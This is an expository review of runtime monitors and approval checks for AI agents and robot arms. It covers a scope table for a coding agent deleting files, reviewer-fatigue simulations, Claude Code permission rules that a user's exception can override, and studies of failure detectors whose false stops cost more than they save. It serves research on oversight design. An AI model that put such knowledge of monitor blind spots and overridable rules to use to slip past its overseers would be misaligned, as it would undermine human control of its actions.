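Writing a scope statement for a coding agent, like rationalizing a plant's alarms, requires someone to decide in advance what counts as abnormal, so the software doesn't have to guess. A full rationalization entry would also cover the response, as in the example below for an invented team whose agent deletes stored artifacts, the files that builds and experiments leave behind.

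| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Deleting stored artifacts |
| Hazard | The files belong to a colleague, or a released product still uses them |
| Consequence | Permanent loss; repeating an experiment takes up to a week |
| Authorized scope | Files in the development environment, owned by the user, from the login project, over 90 days old |
| Evidence the checker needs | A current list with each file's owner, environment and age |
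| Inside the scope | Delete without asking |
| Outside the scope, or owner unknown | Halt and ask |
| Who responds | The user; for a colleague's files, that colleague |
| Time the response takes | Two minutes |
| Time available | Days, unless the disk is nearly full |
| Default if nobody answers | Keep the files, finish the rest of the task and list what remains |
| Record | Author, date, and the blocks and approvals since the last review |

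Old files can wait until Monday, so the agent has time to ask. Waiting by default is also harmless here, unlike when the robotaxis kept waiting in the road. If the disk were filling up and about to stop a live service, the agent would have less time to ask and would need a different default.

A plant's review team rejects an alarm if nobody can name a response to it. The equivalent test for a permission prompt is whether users are likely to answer anything other than yes. If users have approved a kind of command a thousand times and nobody can describe a case in which they should refuse it, the team should allow it by rule and drop the prompt.

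Claude Code already has settings for such decisions. A company can describe in plain sentences which code repositories and servers it trusts and which actions to block. Users can review recent blocks and run a command that checks custom rules for ambiguity. Change control is weaker. Anthropic warns in its guide that a developer's own exception can override one of the company's ordinary blocks, much as an operator on a night shift might change an alarm's setpoint. Only a hard denial or a separate deny rule prevents this. A user who replaces a list of rules and leaves out the marker for the defaults also discards every built-in rule on that list.

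Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for clarification when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often it would have to ask. An agent that asked fifty times a day would bring back the frequent interruptions that the automatic checker was meant to replace.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to work out how often a system should ask. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, C, and then gets worse. After n requests, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

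r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A language model scores each of 125 actions for risk, and the system sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can therefore get through either because the system doesn't send it to the reviewer or because the reviewer is too tired to notice it.

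| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every approval request is less safe than sending about two thirds of them, because the extra requests are mostly for harmless actions and take attention away from the dangerous ones.

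The study used a simulated reviewer, and Turan says the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The 64% to 72% range should not be copied as a setting. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, whereas nearly all of a coding agent's ordinary commands are harmless, so the safest share in practice is probably far lower. The simulated reviewer also performs unrealistically well. Even at its most tired, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of a session.

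Turan also used three language models with different attitudes to risk as simulated reviewers of the same 125 actions. The cautious one considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. If a team doesn't define "risky", its members will have similar disagreements with each other and with the checker.

If attention is this limited, an agent should ask only when the user knows something the checker can't find out. Under the artifact entry, for example, an agent that finds 200 old files, three with no recorded owner, deletes the other 197 and asks one question about those three.

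## Robot arms run by learned policies and the price of a false stop

A coding agent that is unsure about three files can skip them and finish the rest of the job, but when a robot arm halts partway through a task, somebody often has to put the objects back and start the attempt again. A false stop therefore causes much more than a short delay. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) works out when the risk of a false stop is worth taking. In simulation with two capable robot policies, none of the monitors tested gave a net benefit.

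### How a learned policy moves an arm

A conventional industrial arm repeats movements that an engineer programmed. A newer kind of arm runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained mostly to imitate recorded demonstrations. The model takes in camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot", and outputs a chunk of movements for the next several steps. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk, and then the model uses new images to produce the next one.

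The model receives no new observations while the arm carries out a chunk of actions. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 50 steps at ten steps a second, so each chunk lasted five seconds. If a block slips from the gripper 1.5 seconds into a chunk, the arm will continue for another 3.5 seconds as though it still held the block.

These policies often fail on new tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives typical success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks from training and 30% to 60% on unfamiliar ones. Many failures are undramatic. For example, the arm freezes, or it misses an object and still goes through the motion of placing it on a plate.

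### What the monitors measure

Gu and colleagues based their monitor's risk score on the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it outputs a movement. They collected successful and failed runs and trained a small network to tell them apart. Failed runs often had similar features even when the tasks differed, so they hoped one monitor could cover tasks that weren't in its training data.

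*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two other signals in a monitor called FIPER. One is disagreement between sampled actions. The policy has some randomness, so FIPER can draw a batch of action chunks from the same images and compare them. A large spread can be harmless, as when half the samples pass an obstacle safely on the left and half on the right. FIPER therefore divides the action space into cells and calculates the entropy of the samples across them, which is low when they fall into a few tight clusters and high when they scatter.

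FIPER's other signal is unfamiliar input. Römer and colleagues trained a network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only scenes from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on scenes unlike those, so the size of its error shows how unfamiliar a scene is.

A policy can cope with some unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, much like an industrial plant shutdown that requires two sensors to detect a fault. With the thresholds that gave the best overall results, it caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could raise an alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

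The simplest signal is time since progress. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted how many chunks had passed since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. The count needs no access to the policy, but it can only detect a failure after the arm has been stuck for a while.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

All these scores need a threshold. Engineers usually have few recorded failures to set it with, because making an arm fail on purpose can break things. Conformal calibration avoids the problem by using successful runs alone. The designer chooses an acceptable false-stop rate, α, which here means the share of successful runs that the monitor halts. They then record the highest risk score in each of n successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the score at this position:

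position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 50 runs and a false-stop target of 5%, the threshold is the 49th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false stop is 2/51, or 3.9%.

Using each run's highest score matters because a monitor checks the arm many times. If it had an independent 1% chance of a false halt at each step, it would halt 89% of 220-step runs. Several of these monitors also vary the threshold during the run, because even successful runs tend to have higher scores at some stages than at others.

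The method needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% false-stop target and 99 for a 1% target. With ten runs and a 5% target, the threshold would be the 11th of ten scores, which doesn't exist. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their two real-world tasks, too few to guarantee any rate below about 9%. The guarantee also holds only on average across calibration sets. A set of 50 runs has about a 28% chance of producing a threshold whose true false-stop rate is above 5%.

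Conformal calibration promises nothing about missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores could meet its false-stop target perfectly.

### When new tasks don't resemble the old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new successful runs are statistically just like the calibration runs. Giving the robot a new task can break this assumption immediately.

Gu and colleagues calibrated their monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. It halted more successful runs than the target allowed in three of five benchmarks, and none of the rival methods met the target consistently either. On a real arm with 13 tasks, some held out for testing, the scores also distinguished failed runs from successful ones poorly. Given one of each from an unfamiliar task, the best monitor scored the failed run higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for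 guessing.

Smaller changes can also cause false alarms. Römer and colleagues changed the size, position or starting arrangement of objects in most of their test runs. With the thresholds that carry a guarantee, FIPER flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, against an average target of 5.5%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found the largest gap between intended and actual false-stop rates, using a monitor modelled on the one by Gu and colleagues. They chose its threshold on validation data to give 5% false stops, but it halted 26.5% of successful runs on held-out tasks. A developer can recalibrate for each new task, but the arm must first complete that task successfully a few dozen times without a trustworthy monitor.

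### 128,340 restarts from saved states

With a real arm, nobody can find out what it would have done if the monitor had not halted it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a simulator, where they could save the complete state of the arm and policy and restart from it repeatedly. They ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, for 1,562 episodes of tabletop tasks, of which 262 failed. They then restarted from saved states 128,340 times. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states without changes, and every replay reproduced the original movements exactly.

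In some restarts the policy carried on directly, while in others the arm first ran a scripted recovery of 20 or 30 steps, in which it froze, released anything it was holding, backed away and returned control to the policy. The researchers called a state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the policy had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task from there. They calculated how much was lost by stopping and resetting from the episode records, since a reset begins a new attempt.

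In the main tests, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 task variants with altered conditions. Only 14 of these failures contained a saved state from which carrying on was good enough, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of the 220 allowed. With the scripted recovery, 33 failures contained a recoverable state, and the last one typically came at step 64. But the time-since-progress monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, so most of them probably came too late for either option.

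The alarms came too late partly because the chance to recover disappears early. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. The recovery script did not always help. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

### The break-even false-stop rate

Even if an attempt is beyond saving, stopping it early saves time. Every failure in the study lasted until the 220-step limit and then needed a reset anyway, so a correct stop saves only the steps that remained. A false stop costs a reset and a whole new attempt, minus the time that the interrupted attempt would still have taken. Setting total savings equal to total costs gives the highest false-stop rate at which the monitor is worth having:

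f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × c × (T − t) / K

K = 1 + C − c × (S − s)

K is the loss from one false stop, measured in resets. The table gives the other quantities for OpenVLA-OFT with the time-since-progress monitor.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of episodes that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures the monitor detects | 87.9% |
| T | Length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
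| t | Average step of a correct alarm | 133 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 resets |
| C | Cost per completed task with no monitor | 0.297 resets |
| S | Usual length of the successful episodes it halts | 116 steps |
| s | Average step of a false alarm | 62 |

A correct stop saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets. A false stop loses the equivalent of 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. With p / (1 − p) equal to 0.159, the break-even false-stop rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241, or 1.01%.

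The monitor's actual false-stop rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor raised the number of resets per completed task from 0.297 to 0.381, an increase of 28%.

About two thirds of this monitor's alarms were correct, a far higher share than in any of the hospital studies. But one false stop cancelled the benefit of 14 correct ones, so 93% of its alarms would have had to be correct for the monitor to break even.

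Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would lose money if it halted more than 2.8% to 3.3% of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs, or 2.0% to 2.4% of π0.5's. A monitor set to halt the customary 5% of successful runs would therefore lose money on both policies, however well it detected failures.

The result depends on the penalty assigned to a reset, which the researchers set equal to ten typical successful runs. They repeated the calculation for the time-since-progress monitor with penalties from 2 to 20 runs, and the monitor lost every time.

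### No monitor beat leaving the arm alone

The table shows how much each monitor added to the cost of a completed task when its alarms led to a stop and a reset. Every monitor except the fixed clock had a target of 5% false stops.

| Monitor | Policy | Added cost, in resets |
|---|---|---|
| Time since progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.084 |
| Jerky movements | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.056 |
| Jerky movements | π0.5 | 0.070 |
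| Internal features | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.499 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | π0.5 | 0.024 |
| Fixed clock: stop at step 168 | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.004 |

The fixed clock, which uses no information about the arm, did about as well as no monitor and better than the monitors that use such information. The disagreement monitor halted only 2.3% of successful runs but still did slightly worse than the clock.

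Choosing thresholds to minimize cost did not fix the monitors' problems. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and response tested, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data.

Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly did better than letting the arm run uninterrupted.

Most of these monitors would have passed standard tests. Across the main and weakened conditions, measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but the cost comparison was favourable in none of 15. One reason is that failed episodes always lasted 220 steps and successful ones were usually shorter, so a counter of elapsed steps could identify failures perfectly by the end. When the researchers scored the time-since-progress monitor only on the early part of each episode, its chance of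 ranking a failed episode above a successful one fell from 98% to 64%.

The monitors did better on policies that failed more often. On a weakened OpenVLA-OFT that failed 34% of its episodes, the internal-features monitor saved 0.043 resets per completed task. It beat having no monitor in three of six tests on the weakened policies. This follows from the formula, in which the highest false-stop rate at which a monitor still helps rises with p / (1 − p). That ratio is 0.16 when 13.7% of episodes fail and 0.52 when 34% fail. A developer who improves a policy therefore needs to recheck whether its monitor is still worth using.

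### Adding damage to the formula

The study counts time and resets but not injury or damage. Its simulated arms could waste 220 steps without any risk of breaking a customer's glass or crushing a finger. The results therefore show that these monitors were a poor way to save time, but they don't settle whether an arm near people should have one.

Harm can be added to the formula. Let H be the damage, measured in resets, that a correct stop prevents:

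f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × (c × (T − t) + H) / K

Suppose, for example, that H is one reset. A correct stop then saves 1.090 resets instead of 0.090, and the break-even rate rises from 1.01% to about 12%. The exact figure is about 11%, because the new attempt after a false stop may also fail and do damage, which increases the expected loss from a false stop. The time-since-progress monitor, at 7.25%, would be well worth having.

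The monitor would break even at an H of only about 0.6. If a reset takes $20 of a technician's time, that means a failure would have to cause about $12 of preventable damage. Failures in many real tasks probably cause more than that, so a company should estimate H before it cites the study as a reason to switch a monitor off.

But H includes only damage that the alarm comes early enough to prevent. If an arm knocks over a glass at step 60 and the alarm comes at step 133, H is zero for that failure.

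### Earlier alarms and gentler responses

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two detectors to try to raise alarms earlier. The first measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. It reacts quickly but makes more mistakes. The second compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably in trouble. Successful runs also include some changes of plan, so this detector averages its score over time, which makes it slower. The combined monitor raises an alarm if either detector does, whereas FIPER requires both of its detectors to do so.

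To compare timing, they recorded how far into an episode each detector caught a failure, counting a missed failure as caught at the end of the episode. They then combined the results over a range of precision levels. The table shows the averages for a policy called X-VLA in simulation.

| Detector | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Detection-time score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.87 | 0.20 |
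| Changes of plan | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Either one | 0.94 | 0.18 |

With X-VLA, the combination detected failures earlier than either detector alone and was nearly as accurate as the better one. With π0.5 in the same simulations, it was no better than the plan detector alone. In six tasks on a real arm, it ranked in the top three of six methods nearly every time. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. But Seligmann and colleagues warn that it can miss a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They also warn that it should not be the only protection around people.

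Liu and colleagues used a monitor to catch mistakes the policy makes confidently. It predicts how the scene should change if the current chunk of actions is working, then compares that prediction with the camera's view. In a quarter of their natural test episodes, the policy's uncertainty was low but the monitor's risk score was high, and these episodes contained 48% of all failures.

A detection counted as timely only if a repair could take effect while at least one of the tested repairs could still save the run. With a 5% target for false alarms, the monitor detected 77.9% of failures in time. A version whose predictions ignored the arm's movements detected only 48.6% in time, because it could not distinguish expected changes in the scene from unexpected ones.

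After an alarm in this system, the arm keeps moving while the policy rewrites the rest of the current chunk of movements. The arm switches to the new movements after three more steps, about 0.3 seconds. In simulated runs with disturbances such as a shove to an object, one such rewrite saved 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Waiting for the next chunk saved 7.4% and ruined 4.8%.

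If a saved run and a ruined run count equally, this repair does more good than harm as long as more than about 14% of alarms are correct. The stop and reset required 93%. These figures come from different simulated tasks, and the 14% ignores the time a repair takes, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers should look for a less disruptive response before a more accurate monitor. Two thirds of the time-since-progress monitor's alarms are correct, well above 14%, so it could be used with the repair if its alarms came early enough for the repair to work.

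## Monitors that watch software agents for signs of failure

A stuck software agent usually looks busy, unlike a stuck robot arm, which often stands still. A coding agent may spend an hour repeatedly editing a file, running the tests and getting the same error. A permission checker would probably approve each command because none is dangerous. A runtime monitor has to follow the whole sequence of steps to notice that the agent is making no progress. It can then stop the agent, warn it, restart it or hand the task to someone else.

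### Loops in a coding agent's trace

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor from traces, the step-by-step records of past runs. They labelled each step with an activity, such as searching, editing or submitting, and used the labels to make a state machine. This is a map with one state for each activity, plus a starting state, and an arrow wherever one activity had followed another. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, the map contains a loop between searching and editing. Their map of 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to fix reported bugs, had only 25 states, although 82% of the routes through it occurred just once.

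The monitor follows a new run on this map and calculates its cycle rate, a measure of how much the run loops. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about 55 times on average, and successful ones about 25. In 44% of the failed runs, the agent got stuck editing, with a cycle rate of about 0.92. In the rest, it usually submitted a wrong fix after far fewer steps, and the cycle rate was about 0.76. A loop detector is therefore much better suited to runs that get stuck editing than to the other failures.

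### Choosing between a reset and a notice

Cho and colleagues tested several thresholds on recorded runs, without halting any agent. With the threshold at 0.957, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. They suggest using the higher threshold for automatic resets, where a false alarm throws away good work, and the lower one for alerting a person.

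A precision of 86.4% is only slightly better than the 84.3% that would come from flagging every run, because 84.3% of the runs failed. The published percentages match a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded, so the sensitive setting flagged 45 of the 63 successful runs. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates of how many extra tasks the agent would solve if an automatic reset gave it one new attempt. The first estimate assumes that every new attempt has a 16% chance of success, the average for these runs. The second assumes that tasks the agent would have failed are harder, and that a new attempt at one of them has only a 5% chance.

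| Threshold | Failed runs flagged (of 337) | Successful runs flagged (of 63) | Extra tasks solved, 16% | Extra tasks solved, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 287 | 45 | +7 | −24 |
| 0.842 | 220 | 23 | +15 | −8 |
| 0.917 | 131 | 6 | +16 | +1 |
| 0.957 | 38 | 0 | +6 | +2 |

The best reset threshold therefore depends on how well the agent does after a reset. A few false stops are worth accepting if new attempts do as well as the average run, but only the strictest settings are safe if new attempts rarely succeed. Even the strictest could have a false-stop rate of nearly 5%, since 63 successful runs are too few to rule that out.

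A false notice does less damage than a false halt because the agent keeps running, so more false alarms are acceptable for notices. But the sensitive setting would send 332 notices for 400 runs, and checking those runs would turn up failures only slightly more often than checking runs at random. If a person has time to look at 40 runs, the strict setting is the better choice for notices too, because all 38 runs it flags are failing.

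The same kind of rule did worse on other agents. A version that also counted how many different states a run had visited had 31% precision for a customer-service agent in a simulated shop, slightly below that agent's failure rate. On SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, precision was 16%, no better than flagging every run. Cho and colleagues attribute this to maps with too few states to tell one kind of failure from another. Loops can also be a good sign. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped 9.9 times and failed runs 6.4 times.

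As with any monitor, precision would also fall if the agent improved. If the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the 0.750 setting would have a precision of about 12% for a coding agent that failed 10% of its tasks.

### Scores that rise and never fall

Many monitors add up signs of trouble during a run. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested one that models the frustration a human developer would feel. Errors raise a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.7 triggers an alarm to pause the agent. Modgil replayed five debugging runs of 28 to 59 actions. In each, the score crossed the threshold between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end, so the alarm was on for 39% to 80% of the run's actions. In one run, the alarm came on at action 15 of 56 and stayed on, although the agent eventually fixed the bug. Plant operators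 would call this a standing alarm, and it doesn't show when to step in.

An audit traced the saturation to the monitor. Modgil had first attributed it to the agents, which seemed to accumulate frustration without recovering. The monitor's score was supposed to decay with time, but the replay software gave it an elapsed time of zero between actions. None of the monitor's eight rules could lower the score either. The agents used language that suggested recovery in 21 of 218 steps, but the monitor could not register it.

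Agents often recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them on their own, typically within two or three steps, though some corrections took up to 78. One agent, for example, typed an airport code into the browser's address bar and then went back to the right field. A monitor that waits a few steps before it acts would avoid many needless interruptions, much as defibrillators set to wait longer avoided needless shocks, provided that the agent hasn't already sent an email or deleted a file by mistake. Duan and colleagues did not test interventions, so they couldn't measure how much harm waiting would do.

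### Seconds or steps

Once the decay worked, the monitor had a different problem. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) replayed 20 runs, including the original five, and varied only the time between actions. The frustration score loses half its excess about every 150 seconds.

| Seconds between actions | Runs that ever crossed 0.7 (of 20) | Actions with the alarm on (median per run) |
|---|---|---|
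| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is identical in every row. A simpler score, which Modgil also tested, makes the cause easier to calculate. Let t be the seconds since the last action, and let e be 1 if the action produced an error and 0 if it didn't:

new score = old score × 2^(−t/150) + 0.15 × e

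The software caps the score at 1. If a third of actions produce errors, each action adds 0.05 on average. Without the cap, the score would level off when the decay between actions cancels that increase, at 0.05 / (1 − 2^(−t/150)), where t is the number of seconds between actions. With 1.5 seconds between actions, that level is about 7, so the capped score stays near 1 and the alarm stays on. With 30 seconds, it is about 0.39, and the alarm will probably never sound. With a minute between actions, the score would level off at 0.62, below the threshold, even if every action produced an error.

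Software agents act at irregular intervals. In five test runs with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, the median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds, but one slow set of tests took 16 seconds. If a person has to approve each step, the gaps can easily exceed a minute. The same monitor could therefore go off constantly at one company and never at another.

Version 2 of *Bistable by Construction* includes an erratum correcting version 1's claim that real coding agents act fast enough to keep the alarm on, which went beyond the evidence from one small model. In a companion paper, a commercial agent with stronger models acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the score never reached its cap. The erratum also corrects how Modgil had logged the timings, and withdraws a correlation between the two scores that only reflected how many errors each run contained. The erratum does not change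 the results in the table.

A cumulative-sum test avoids the clock. It counts in steps, adds each error to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance k each time, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + e − k)

Modgil used an allowance of 0.1 and an alarm level of 1. The test gave the same alarms at every interval because its formula does not include time. But it also gave 26 alarms in a typical run, and the runs had only 25 to 59 actions. The allowance was probably too small. Errors occurred on 9% to 64% of actions, so in nearly every run they raised the total faster than the allowance lowered it.

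The allowance should lie between the error rates of a healthy run and a stuck one. Suppose these rates are 30% and 70%, with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 3. If errors are independent, the test detects a stuck agent after about 13 steps on average, and a healthy agent sets off a false alarm about once every 690 steps. Real errors come in clusters, so false alarms would be more frequent, as they are with correlated plant sensors.

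Modgil also tried an alarm with a deadband, as plant engineers use. It sounds only when the frustration score rises through 0.7, and it cannot sound again until the score has dropped below 0.5. In every test, it sounded at most three times per run. This prevents the standing alarm but not the silence at long intervals, when the score never reaches 0.7.

### Accurate predictions that made agents worse

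In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict after each step whether an agent would fail. On new tasks, it gave a failing case a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the predicted probability of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

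They tested this with three agent models on questions that require several searches (HotpotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld). The table gives the success rate without the monitor, then the best rate among four versions with it.

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
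| GAIA (30) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The monitor helped only on the chores, which the agents nearly always failed, and even there only Qwen's gain was clearly more than chance. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes it ruins. Then

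change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 of the chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points.

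Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on a monitor. Fifty tasks may be too few, though, because an agent that fails 89% of them succeeds on only five or six per pass, which leaves very few successes for estimating d.

With Qwen on HotpotQA, none of the six thresholds tested between 40% and 90% made the monitor helpful. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, compared with 57% without a monitor. It was 51% at the original threshold and 49% when equally frequent interventions came at random moments. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. Forbidding interventions before the third step is a simple precaution.

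Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that would have failed, would have added 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running every task twice and always keeping the better answer would have added 7 to 11, although no real system chooses perfectly.

These interventions were crude, and a more useful response could change the result, as it did when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced a robot arm's full reset with a scripted recovery. But a stronger response doesn't guarantee a gain. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, a 2026 study of agent interventions, a small model attempted each task first, and a rule handed runs with visible errors to a stronger model. Of the tasks handed over, 98% to 100% were failures, yet the scheme still missed the success criterion the researchers had set in advance.

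### Which failing runs can be saved

The probability that an agent will fail if it continues doesn't show whether another option would work better. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both by replaying ALFWorld runs by two small models up to a chosen point, then trying each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting.

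Where the predicted probability of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated one confidence score, reducing its average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve because the adjustment left the cases in the same order.

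Changing what the monitor was trained to predict helped much more. The new monitor used the same inputs and the same type of model, but it predicted how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a success is worth about one point.

They then tested a fuller version on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 taking over when called.

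| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| When a handover looks worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The second rule could also quit hopeless tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the benefit of quitting from the benefit of better handovers. Its advantage was smaller in other tests. It cut the loss by about a third on a set of simulated science experiments, and by less than a tenth on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was for the same model to check its own answer.

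The cost rule can allow for halts that don't always work, but applying the same discount to every run isn't enough here, because some failing runs are more likely to be rescued than others. Two runs that are both 80% likely to fail should be treated differently if an expert could save one and nobody could save the other.

### When would a person step in?

A monitor can be tuned by asking people where they would have interrupted the agent, but people can disagree widely. In *The Saturation Trap*, Modgil gave three trained annotators the same written instructions and the same 56-action debugging run. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Together they marked 23 different actions, of which two annotators agreed on six and all three agreed on none. Their overall agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also disagreed about what the agent should do when interrupted. One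 mostly wanted it to explain what was unclear, while another more often wanted it to consider alternatives.

This evidence comes from one run and three annotators, one of whom had to start again after marking 53 of the 56 actions for the same kind of intervention. More annotators or clearer instructions might improve agreement. Language models were no more consistent. When Modgil ran Claude twice with identical settings, it marked 6 actions the first time and 13 the second.

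A threshold tuned to one annotator's marks would mostly reproduce that person's habits. It is better to tune it to whether the run failed and whether stepping in improved the result, because a developer can check both. Zhang and colleagues' replays measure both, using about twice as much computation as letting each run continue. In a related test, a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches gave 92% of the benefit. Replays require a system that the developer can rewind. When an agent's actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer, the developer has to switch the monitor on for a random half of the tasks and compare the results.
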